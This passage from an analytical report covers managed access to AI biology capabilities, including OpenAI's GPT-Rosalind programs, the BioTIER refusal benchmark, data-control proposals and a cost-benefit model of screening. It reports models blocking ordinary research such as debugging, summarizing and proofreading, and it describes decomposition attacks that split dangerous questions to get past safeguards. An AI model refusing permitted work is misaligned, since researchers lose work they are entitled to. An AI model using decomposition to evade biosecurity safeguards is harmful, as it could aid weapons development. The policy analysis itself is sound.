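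The first partners include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* also lists SecureDNA, which uses the model for the same purpose. OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help design medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen enzymes for treatments and to characterize new biological threats. The last task is dual-use because an attacker could also use a detailed account of a threat.

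These are plans, and the announcements report no finished tool or measured benefit. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is using the model to try to produce epidemic vaccines within 100 days, including one for an Ebola strain that had no licensed vaccine. Nobody has yet reported how much time the model saved.

*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) cites a February experiment as OpenAI's most concrete laboratory result up to then. OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks had used GPT-5 to run an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40 percent. That figure reflects the whole setup, including the robots and human help with samples. The experiment also predated GPT-Rosalind, so it cannot show whether special access is valuable.

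Buntz also observed that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access, a week after President Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models. The order Trump signed soon afterwards still leaves companies to decide which scientists to approve.

### Who can meet the Trusted Access terms

Trusted Access for Biology Research is for organizations that want to use OpenAI's main models instead of GPT-Rosalind. Approved uses include biomedical research, clinical and public-health work, vaccine and diagnostic development, data analysis and supervised teaching. Each customer may do only what it described in its application, and must tell OpenAI if the information in it changes. OpenAI doesn't specify which blocked subjects approved customers can access.

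OpenAI has not explained how it applies the terms to different kinds of applicant. Their wording suggests the following.

| Term | University | Hospital | Five-person startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Easy to verify, but a professor may need the administration to sign | Easy to verify, but a doctor may need management to sign | A founder can sign, but there may be little public record to check |
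| Use that fits the institution's mission | Research and supervised teaching fit | Clinical work fits, and so does research if the hospital does any | Fits if biology is its business |
| Misconduct reporting and controls on staff misuse | Probably in place | Probably in place | Has to create them |
| Named person who monitors use | Can appoint someone outside the laboratory | Can appoint someone outside the research team | Probably one of the users |
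| Notice of suspected misuse within 24 hours | Harder with many separate laboratories | Feasible if security staff are on call | Quick to send, if someone notices |

The startup's difficulty is mostly its size. Anonymous complaints are hard to keep anonymous among five people, and if the founder oversees everyone's use, nobody oversees the founder's. However, OpenAI lists the following staff controls as examples: regular reviews of who has access, dividing sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate. A startup that cannot divide duties might satisfy OpenAI with access reviews and background checks.

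The terms also include an indemnity. If someone uses a customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, the customer must pay the damages and legal costs. The clause sets no upper limit and overrides any conflicting term in the customer's main contract. It covers "any use" of the credentials, which appears to include use by someone who stole them.

Government bodies that cannot legally agree to such a clause are exempt, which may help some public universities and hospitals. Private ones have to accept open-ended liability, and their lawyers may object. A startup can sign more easily because it has less to lose, but it could never pay for the harm from an outbreak, so the clause protects OpenAI's finances better than it protects the public. The Right to Try Act, by comparison, shields doctors as well as drug companies from lawsuits.

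OpenAI could suspend access for any of the three applicants at its sole discretion, and the terms provide no way to appeal. A suspension might set a university project back by months, and a startup that built its research around the model could fail. A hospital would be unwise to let patient care depend on the model.

### What is open now

By December 2026, OpenAI offered several routes to its restricted biology capabilities, and a subscription did not include access to any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of GPT-Rosalind, Discovery and Research, each with its own safeguards.

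| Route | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations with a suitable research purpose | Main models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organizations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | An older Rosalind model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring than Research |
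| Rosalind Research | The same organizations, after a more demanding review | Models for frontier work, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of customers |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Free seats, without access for the laboratory's own software |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through their own software |

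GPT-Rosalind has been available to eligible organizations outside the United States since June. OpenAI announced the academic plan in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* on October 15, but the plan is still only for US universities. It also lacks some of the privacy arrangements that OpenAI offers to large customers, so laboratories at teaching hospitals cannot assume that they may enter patient data.

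Discovery and Research customers may use the models only for internal work. A startup could use GPT-Rosalind to look for a drug, for example, but could not build the model into a product for other laboratories.

OpenAI has published no count of applications or approvals for any of these programs, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate, although they can for the FDA's expanded access program. OpenAI tells biodefense applicants only that it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on rejected ones.

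### Working without approval

Anyone can use OpenAI's main models for biology, along with two free plugins for its programming tool Codex. One plugin connects the model to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and the other analyzes sequencing data. Rosalind Workbench, which adds guided workflows and protein structure viewers, also works without access to GPT-Rosalind. A scientist without approval can therefore search the literature, look up a protein or check the quality of sequencing data, unless the request triggers a safeguard.

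Some users report frequent blocks. In the OpenAI forum post *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab complained that since GPT-5.6 the company's tools had blocked even debugging code and summarizing results. Blocked users see a message that OpenAI cannot show the content and that eligible researchers can apply for Trusted Access. Unlike Anthropic's fallback, the message does not come with an answer from a weaker model.

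Several scientists describe similar problems in another forum discussion, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. One left Codex working overnight before a deadline and found that it had stopped. A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about how acidity changes inside cells infected with an enterovirus. Another user only wanted to proofread a finished manuscript. People who have no trouble rarely post on such forums, so the complaints do not show how common the blocks are.

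They do show that some researchers have no way to apply. The Taiwanese virologist cannot apply with a personal account, and the university has no budget for an institutional one. A doctoral student in the United States, who reports limits on half of their work, has the same problem. The student suggests that OpenAI verify individuals once a year, using identity and background checks, academic records and publications. This would help researchers whose institutions will not sign, but OpenAI would no longer have an employer to oversee the researcher and promise to pay for damage.

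Blocked researchers can also switch to open-weight models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a September test that asked several models about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. A molecular biologist graded the best answers from the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85 percent, and the answer from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75 percent. The test used a single question and did not include OpenAI's models.

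### Protein design with GPT-6

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets.

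The success rate probably varied a lot between targets. The Japanese report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026) gives 18 successes for the inflammatory protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. The Chinese report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026) compares the overall rate with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. The comparison is rough because easier targets would raise either figure.

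In a second experiment, the models wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 redesigned versions of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 bound to their target, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies. These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, probably because the models started from proteins that already bound their targets.

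OpenAI's strongest model for designing proteins is an internal research model, and the company has not announced a release. In a computer test that involved building proteins around a required structure, 43.7 percent of its designs succeeded, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed the internal model's lead, and OpenAI cautions that some benchmark scores may reflect what the models memorized in training.

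GPT-6.2 is one of OpenAI's main models, so withholding GPT-Rosalind does not by itself stop people from designing proteins with OpenAI's models. An unapproved user can try to repeat the work with GPT-6.2, but its safeguards may block the attempt. If they do, an experienced protein designer can download RFdiffusion for free. A doctor or biologist who cannot run specialized software would lose more.

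## Proposals to sort biological tools, data and questions by risk

OpenAI and Anthropic can set rules only for their own models. A scientist they block can turn to another developer, and so can someone who wants to cause harm. Three proposals published in 2026 would set common rules for many developers, covering biological design tools, their training data, and the questions people ask general AI models.

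### Tools: the NTI framework

Carter and Butchello (2026) divide biological design tools into four risk levels in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that also works on biological threats, and interviewed developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

A developer sets a tool's level by asking how someone could misuse it. The framework lists misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool. For example, someone might use a tool that predicts a pathogen's properties to identify traits that would make the pathogen more harmful. Three features can then raise the level: training on new laboratory data instead of public data, producing designs unlike anything in nature, and working across many kinds of organism. The framework has no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could rate the same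 tool differently. A full assessment would need experts who know how weapons programs work, and many developers have no access to such experts.

The checks on users depend on the risk level and on whether users run the tool on the developer's servers or download a copy.

| Risk level | Example | Who may use it on the developer's servers | Who may download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
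| 2 (low) | Broad model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Everyone | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 3 (medium) | Designs gene therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool |
| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new data on what their variants do | Identifiable users with a reason to need the tool | The same users, if a specific project requires it |

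The developer confirms an affiliation by checking an email address or phone number and looking for a link to an institution or relevant group. Users who must give a reason also show government ID or take a call, and provide evidence, such as publications, that they belong to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer might also examine grant documents or ask a colleague who knows the plans.

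Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that sell synthetic DNA. Those companies check risky orders more strictly than the framework would require for users of the riskiest tools, which makes sense because the companies ship physical material. People who use a tool on the developer's servers need fewer checks than people who download it, because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind already lets anyone use its protein model AlphaFold 3 online but allows only noncommercial users to download it.

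All this costs money, and a university laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to keep checking users for years. Carter and Butchello therefore ask funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the procedures, and to pay for shared platforms that host many tools and check users for developers. They also want funders to support standard license agreements, methods for rating risk and better ways to monitor use.

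The framework is voluntary, and it comes late for many existing tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was, so developers had not restricted the riskier tools more.

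### Data: five Biosecurity Data Levels

Keeping a model private does little good if others have the code, training data and computing power to build an equivalent. Bloomfield and colleagues' *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues that computing and coding skills are now widely available, while producing biological data still takes money and expertise. That makes data a good place for controls.

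The controls have to come early because nobody can recall dangerous data once it is on the open web, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out. Before publication, only the laboratories that produced the data hold it. Early control could also make it safer to release models openly, since people who download a model would lack the data needed to restore what its developer left out.

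Bloomfield and colleagues sort data by what it could teach a model about viruses.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below (the vast majority of biological data) | None, though monitoring is optional |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with records of who uses the data |
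| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Confirmation of the user's identity |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

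At levels 3 and 4, researchers would have to bring their code to a secure research environment. The computers would accept no incoming internet connections, and reviewers would check results before the results left. Models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay in that environment. Health researchers in England already analyze patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY, but such systems have not yet been shown to handle large AI training runs.

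The data levels would be binding, like the licensing of dangerous pathogens. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board whose rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have found it difficult or impossible to appeal.

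### Whether leaving data out of Evo 2 worked

Evo 2's developers tried a simpler form of data control. They trained this genome model on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. The model was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. The training data still included viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers later used the Evo models to design 16 such viruses that worked in the laboratory.

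The exclusion was only partly effective. According to Chan and colleagues, Evo 2 gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity after other researchers trained it further on the kind of data its developers had left out. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical version of Evo 2 on data that includes the missing viruses, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the further training restored.

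Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing matched pairs of protein models, one trained without viral data and one unfiltered. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. Much of the loss was in retroviruses, which include both HIV and the lentiviruses that some gene therapies use as carriers, so filtering can also hold back medical work.

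Even without further training, Evo 2 has some ability to analyze the viruses its developers left out of its training data. In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, its largest version rivaled or beat models built for viral data at classifying viruses. This is weak evidence of danger, because classifying a virus is a different task from designing one.

These results support controlling data, because a filtered model needs the right data to regain its lost abilities. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, a model could not easily make up for a missing virus family by learning from others. But the viral sequences missing from Evo 2 are already public, and the proposed levels would apply only to new data. The levels would therefore protect mainly against models that need new experimental data on the effects of particular mutations. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some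 models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if this approach works broadly.

### Questions: the BioTIER benchmark

SecureBio published its refusal test, *BioTIER*, in July 2026. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except vetted researchers testing whether the safeguards work |
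| Biomedical DURC ("dual-use research of concern") | 149 | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The first set includes ways of obtaining dangerous pathogens and evading the screening of DNA orders. The second includes general methods for engineering viruses and measuring how much virus a sample contains. The third includes ordinary biochemistry and harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how biosafety rules work.

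SecureBio put the prompts to 52 models from ten developers without telling them that the user was a verified scientist, so the models should have refused the first two sets. Their refusal rates on those sets ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 percent. Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, but the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3 percent, refusing about 34 of the 144. The refusals clustered in subjects close to the boundary rather than in ordinary biology.

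A model could become stricter without refusing more harmless questions. When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro within weeks, it refused 73.5 percent of the restricted prompts, up from 45.5 percent, and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Over a similar period, the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on restricted prompts fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. The developers had evidently changed their safeguards without renaming the models, so a score is valid only for the date of the test.

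The test counts any substantive answer, even a wrong one, so it does not measure uplift. It is also a poor guide for an access program. A model that followed SecureBio's policy perfectly for a verified scientist would refuse only the 249 prompts in the first set, or 63 percent of the restricted ones. A program that scored 96 percent would be refusing its users answers that the policy allows them.

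The case for common rules is stronger because a strict model's refusal does little to stop a malicious user if a permissive model is just as capable. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts.

### One gene therapy project under all three proposals

Suppose a university team wants to redesign the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, the gene therapy carrier that Anthropic used in its own tests, so that patients' antibodies no longer recognize it. Many patients already have these antibodies, which can stop the treatment from working.

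The NTI framework would make this fairly easy. Carter and Butchello use almost exactly this tool as their example of level 3. The team could use it on the developer's servers after a check of the team's contact details and affiliation, and download it after a closer check of identity and purpose.

The data levels could be stricter. Existing data would stay open, and new sequences of the virus would fall under level 1. But measurements of which shells escape antibodies seem to belong in level 3, because they concern immune evasion in a virus that infects humans. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, though parvovirus B19, from the same family, does. If the board classified data by family, other laboratories might be able to use the team's results only in a secure environment. A rule that named specific viruses could exempt the carrier.

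*BioTIER*'s categories could block the project's central questions altogether. Anyone could ask about the principles of protein engineering, and the team could ask about general virus engineering once verified. However, *BioTIER* lists detailed questions about how mammal-infecting viruses enter cells, and where they can carry inserted genes, among those that models should refuse to answer for anyone. A gene therapy carrier has to enter cells and carry an inserted gene. Questions about immune escape are also on that list, though that category covers pathogens and might not include a harmless carrier.

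The proposals disagree partly because they judge different things. Carter and Butchello rate their example as a medium risk partly because the tool is unlikely to work on other viruses, whereas a general model's explanation might also help someone modify a dangerous virus. That risk justifies caution with general advice, but not refusing a verified team's question about one harmless carrier. Under these rules, the team could download a tool that designs the carrier's shell, but no chatbot would discuss the design with them.

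### Objections from advocates of open science

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warned that restricting large amounts of training data would be impractical and would probably hinder research. Supporters of data controls reply that they want to protect only a narrow band of data. Yassif, writing for NTI, agrees that trying to remove public data would be futile and could harm public health. Yassif would instead control the very large datasets that laboratories have yet to produce, arguing that future models will depend mostly on those.

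This answers the objection for old data. But level 1 would cover new sequences from every virus that infects an animal or plant, so "narrow" describes the upper levels better. A plant scientist tracking a crop disease would also face access checks, though only light ones. Yassif calls it an open question how broad the controls need to be.

Outbreaks are a harder case because scientists need to share data fastest when a virus is most dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. The usefulness of this exemption would depend largely on how quickly someone could declare it, since the first sequences are valuable before anyone knows how far the virus will spread.

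Openness also lets other scientists check results, and many journals require it. One US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that restricting its epidemic model had left it few places to publish. Carter and Butchello reply that platforms could give reviewers full access. They add that open models are not necessarily accessible, since a biologist who cannot install and run a downloaded model may find a simple website more useful, even if it requires registration.

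The benefit of these controls is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite a randomized study of 153 people in which AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology-related laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. Today's models are much stronger, so the laboratory result may be out of date. But controls on design tools and data are aimed mainly at people skilled enough to use them, and neither study tested such people.

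One person told Carter and Butchello that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for the checks, fearing that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A platform run by the US government could also deter foreign users. An independent host might reassure both groups, but it would still hold a record of what each user works on.

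## Whether the case for compassionate use carries over to AI

Doctors who request an unapproved drug usually have a patient who has run out of other treatments and is willing to take a risk. Supporters of AI access programs make a similar case for giving scientists exceptions when a model's safeguards block their work. The biggest difference is that an unapproved drug mainly endangers the patient who agreed to take it, while misuse of a restricted AI capability could harm people who never accepted the risk.

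| Program | Who mainly bears the harm | Who decides | What they check | Share admitted | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA expanded access | The patient | The manufacturer, then FDA and an ethics board | Illness, alternatives, risk, effect on trials | About 99% of requests that reach FDA | The treatment finishes, or FDA stops it |
| Right to Try | The patient | The manufacturer and the doctor | Illness, alternatives, the drug's stage of testing | Unknown | The manufacturer stops supplying the drug, or the drug becomes ineligible |
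| Mayo Clinic plasma program | The patient | The treating doctor | The doctor's license and agreement to the treatment plan | Unknown | FDA's emergency authorization made enrollment unnecessary |
| CDC tecovirimat program | The patient, and others if resistance spreads | The treating doctor, under CDC's plan | Whether the case fits the plan | Unknown | The 14-day course finishes |
| Licensing of dangerous pathogens | People inside and outside the laboratory | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Laboratory safety and security, personal records | About 99% of FBI assessments | The registration lapses after three years, or officials revoke it |
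| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mostly outsiders | Anthropic, in partnership with the US government | Professional standing, declared purpose | Unknown | The grant lapses after six months or a year |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Mostly outsiders | OpenAI | Identity, employer, purpose, internal controls | Unknown | OpenAI ends it at its discretion |

The FDA can allow nearly every request because a wrong decision usually endangers one patient. The equally high approval rate in pathogen licensing is harder to justify because one wrong decision could endanger many people. That rate is reasonable only if almost every applicant is harmless.

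Applied to AI, the argument for compassionate use has four premises:

1. Withholding a capability harms people whom it could help.
2. The exception gives approved users a real benefit over the fallback model.
3. Vetting separates users with good purposes from users with bad ones.
4. The risk that remains after vetting is acceptable.

### What withholding costs patients

When Josh Hardy's doctors asked for brincidofovir, the drug already existed and he might have died within weeks without it. The person asking for a restricted AI capability is usually a researcher, and any benefit to patients is years away, if it comes at all. Few such requests are urgent enough to justify the approval by phone that FDA gives in emergencies. A laboratory responding to an outbreak, or designing a gene therapy for a particular child, comes closer to the medical case.

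Expanded access to AI is less certain to help than compassionate use in medicine, but it can help many more people. If a new drug will save 1,200 lives a year, AI help that brings it to patients a month sooner saves 100 lives. If one approved user in 100,000 speeds up a drug this much, the average benefit is a thousandth of a life per user. This assumes that the later steps also start a month sooner, since patients gain nothing if the laboratory finishes its design early and then waits for a place in a trial.

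OpenAI accepts that its standard safeguards hinder some beneficial research. That is good evidence that scientists lose time, but nobody has measured how much the lost time affects patients.

### What the exception adds

The FDA grants expanded access only if the patient has no comparable or satisfactory alternative. OpenAI lists no similar test for Trusted Access, so applicants do not have to show that the ordinary model did not meet their needs.

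Such a test would be fairly easy to add. An applicant could submit a sample of blocked requests and the fallback model's answers, and a reviewer in the same field could judge what was missing. The review would identify applicants who would gain little from expanded access.

Compared with the fallback, approval helps researchers most in the fields where the developer blocks the most. Virologists and toxicologists, whose subjects Anthropic kept blocked in August, therefore have the best claim to an exception, but wrongly approving someone in these subjects could also do some of the most damage. A developer cannot avoid this conflict by approving only researchers in low-risk fields, because Fable already answers most of their questions, so approval would help them little.

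### The people who never agreed to the risk

A patient who takes an unapproved drug risks their own health in the hope of improving it. The Abigail Alliance based its lawsuit on this idea, claiming a right to try to save one's own life. A vetted scientist cannot make the same claim for access to a restricted AI capability, because the risk also falls on other people. If a malicious user gets the capability and causes an epidemic, the victims will be people who had never heard of the program and could not have consented to its risks.

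The possible harm from a mistaken approval is also much larger with AI. In FDA's expanded access program, a mistaken approval can shorten one patient's life, and FDA can learn from the case before it decides the next one. A single mistaken approval for an AI model could help someone make a weapon, and the harm could outweigh all the good the program had done. The developer might not discover the mistake until after the attack.

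FDA also rarely has to ask whether an applicant wants to hurt someone. Its reviewers look for honest errors, such as an unsafe dose, and usually correct them. An AI developer has to catch people who lie about their purpose and who can study the published rules before they apply. FDA's long record of approving nearly everyone is therefore weak evidence that an AI company could safely do the same.

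Medicine does restrict access for the sake of other people. FDA will not let a patient have a drug if this would interfere with the trials that future patients depend on, and the risk of resistant virus was a reason for caution with tecovirimat. The patient's consent is not enough in these cases because other people would bear part of any harm, and with dual-use AI they would bear nearly all of it.

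Supporters of access can reply that withholding a capability also harms people who never agreed to the restriction. Someone who catches a disease in the months before a vaccine arrives had no say in the AI developer's decision to deny the vaccine's designers access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a strategy for developing countermeasures faster, partly through trusted access. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider use of its models, but it is right that refusing access can also lead to deaths.

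This reply is strongest for research on vaccines, treatments for epidemics and tools that detect outbreaks, where delay could expose many people to danger. It is much weaker for a company developing a slightly more convenient version of an existing pill. The reply also depends on the premise that causing a death and failing to prevent one are equally bad, which many people reject. A developer that gives an attacker the missing piece of a weapon has contributed to the attack, while one that refuses to help a vaccine laboratory has left an existing danger in place. People who see a moral difference between the two would approve access only if the expected benefit were much larger than the expected harm.

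Another reply is that societies often impose risks without asking each person, as they do on people who live near a laboratory that handles anthrax bacteria. But Congress passed the laws for licensing such laboratories, and voters can press for stricter ones, whereas a company can change the terms of its access program on its own.

The patient's right to take a personal risk therefore does not carry over to AI. Supporters of an exception have to show that its total benefit outweighs its total harm, taking into account the harm to outsiders from either granting or refusing it.

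### Wybitul's proposal for access controls

That comparison depends heavily on how well a developer can tell applicants apart. Wybitul proposes a system that refuses dual-use requests by default and opens particular subjects to users who pass a check. It would work in four steps:

1. Experts divide a field into content categories and rate the risk of each.
2. The developer chooses a check for each category.
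3. When the model produces an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category, and responds accordingly.

In Wybitul's example for pathogen biology, anyone can ask about basic knowledge. Users who want protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR have to verify their identity, and those who ask about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. The response can also depend on how confidently the system classifies an answer. It might block an answer that clearly belongs to a restricted category, but allow a borderline one and keep a more detailed record.

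Refusing by default is meant to stop what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks, in which an attacker who cannot get an answer to an obviously dangerous question splits it into several ordinary-looking ones and combines the answers. If the ordinary-looking questions also require a credential, an attacker cannot get the answers through wording alone.

Wybitul considers three ways to build the system. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which would be hard to trick because the restricted knowledge would be missing from the ordinary model. But this could mean maintaining dozens of models. The most practical option is a filter outside the model, which resembles existing safety classifiers but may miss things if it is less capable than the model. The third option would store each restricted subject in its own module inside the model. An attacker who avoided detection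 by keeping a module from switching on would also lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested this design when Wybitul proposed it.

Experts can agree on at least rough categories, as they did for the three sets of questions in *BioTIER*. Wybitul acknowledges that some knowledge may be hard to categorize, because harmless and harmful projects need all the same pieces of it.

The estimate that the strictest version would affect only 0.85 percent of queries may be too low, because it leaves out business customers, including the drug companies that may use the model most for biology. Wybitul searched the topic labels of a million Claude conversations from free and Pro accounts for words such as "virus" and "genome". A similar method put all biology at 2.98 percent.

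Some checks reveal much more than others. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and Wybitul expects it mainly to deter attackers and leave a trail for investigators. A biosafety certificate is harder to get, but it shows only that someone was trained, not what they intend to do. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the anthrax attacker had excellent credentials. The users in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* were also scientists. Vetting can therefore keep out most impostors and many unskilled people, but the premise that it separates good purposes from bad ones is only partly true.

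### How good the screening has to be

An imperfect screen can still make a program worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and one of them wants to build a weapon. Suppose also that the screen stops 90 percent of hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5 percent of legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, though the pool is about the size of the group cleared to handle dangerous pathogens in the United States.

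The screen admits about 9,499 of the 9,999 legitimate applicants and has a one in ten chance of admitting the hostile one. The program does more good than harm if the expected harm from a hostile user with access is less than about 95,000 times the benefit to one legitimate user (9,499 divided by 0.1). Expected harm here means the damage from an attack multiplied by the extra chance of an attack that access creates.

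Without a screen, all 9,999 legitimate applicants benefit, but the hostile one is certain to get in. Open access therefore does more good than harm only if the hostile user's expected harm is less than about 10,000 times a legitimate user's benefit. If that harm is between 10,000 and 95,000 times the benefit, the program does more good than harm only with the screen. If it is less than about 556 times the benefit, screening is a mistake, because the benefit lost by wrongly rejecting 500 scientists outweighs the harm that screening prevents.

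The limits change with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Screened access pays below | Open access pays below |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 95,000 | 10,000 |
| Ten hostile applicants instead of one | 9,500 | 1,000 |
| Screen stops 99% of hostile applicants | 950,000 | 10,000 |
| Screen stops 50% of hostile applicants | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| Screen rejects 50% of legitimate applicants | 50,000 | 10,000 |
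| Screen stops only 5% of hostile applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hostile outsiders steal one approved account in 100,000 | 49,000 | 10,000 |

Failing to stop hostile applicants matters more than rejecting honest ones. The limit halves if the screen rejects half of all honest applicants, but it falls to a fifth if the screen stops 50 percent of hostile applicants instead of 90 percent. This favors strict screening, even though it would turn away thousands of honest scientists.

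If hostile applicants pass as easily as legitimate ones, screening adds nothing and the limit falls back to 10,000. A trained insider with a real employer might pass that easily. The theft of even one account in 100,000 nearly doubles the harm. Checking applicants can't prevent theft, so a program also needs good account security and monitoring after approval.

Whether a real program falls below the limit depends on guesses about rare events. At the earlier figure of a thousandth of a life saved per legitimate user, the screened program saves about 9.5 lives. If access gives a hostile user an extra 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected harm is 50 deaths. Screening reduces this to five, which is fewer than the program saves. If the extra chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected harm is 200 deaths, or 20 after screening, which is more than the program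 saves. The two chances differ by a factor of four, and nobody can currently estimate such a chance that precisely.

The available evidence does not settle which guess is closer. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. Turning such a plan into a weapon would still take much more work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that an AI can attack a computer system directly, whereas someone who wants to cause biological harm has to get materials and equipment and make the procedures work in a laboratory. Each of these steps lowers the chance that access leads to an attack and gives others an opportunity to notice the attempt. The steps are less of a barrier to someone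 who already works in a well-equipped laboratory.

The calculation also gives equal weight to a patient who lives because of a drug and a stranger who dies in an attack. Weighting harm to people who never agreed to the risk ten times as heavily would lower the limit for screened access from 95,000 to 9,500. But the calculation leaves out deterrence. If strict checks discourage hostile people from applying, screening works better than the calculation shows.

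The last of the four premises, that the remaining risk is acceptable, is therefore the least certain. Even without knowing the exact risk, a developer can make it easier to justify by admitting people whose work would bring much larger benefits.

### Differential access for defenders

Cybersecurity researchers have proposed choosing users in roughly this way. "Differential access" means deliberately giving defenders better AI capabilities than attackers can get. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, traces the term to a 2025 report about cybersecurity. Under this approach, developers promote low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, manage access to riskier ones through checks and monitoring, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders. When choosing those defenders, they consider how many other people each one protects and whether it can keep the tool secure.

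Supporters of differential access expect attackers to eventually get similar tools by stealing them, building them or waiting for a public release. If defenders have to wait as long as everyone else, they will be unprepared when that happens. The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, so without a separate program they would hold back defenders as well as attackers.

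Careful selection improves the result in the numerical example. Suppose a program considers 100 organizations instead of 10,000 individual applicants, and each organization's work brings 100 times the benefit of an individual's. If hostile applicants are as rare as before, the total benefit stays about the same, but the expected number of hostile applicants falls from one to 0.01. Screened access would then do more good than harm even if one hostile user's expected harm were about 9.5 million times the original benefit per user. The improvement would be smaller if attackers concentrated on infiltrating these organizations.

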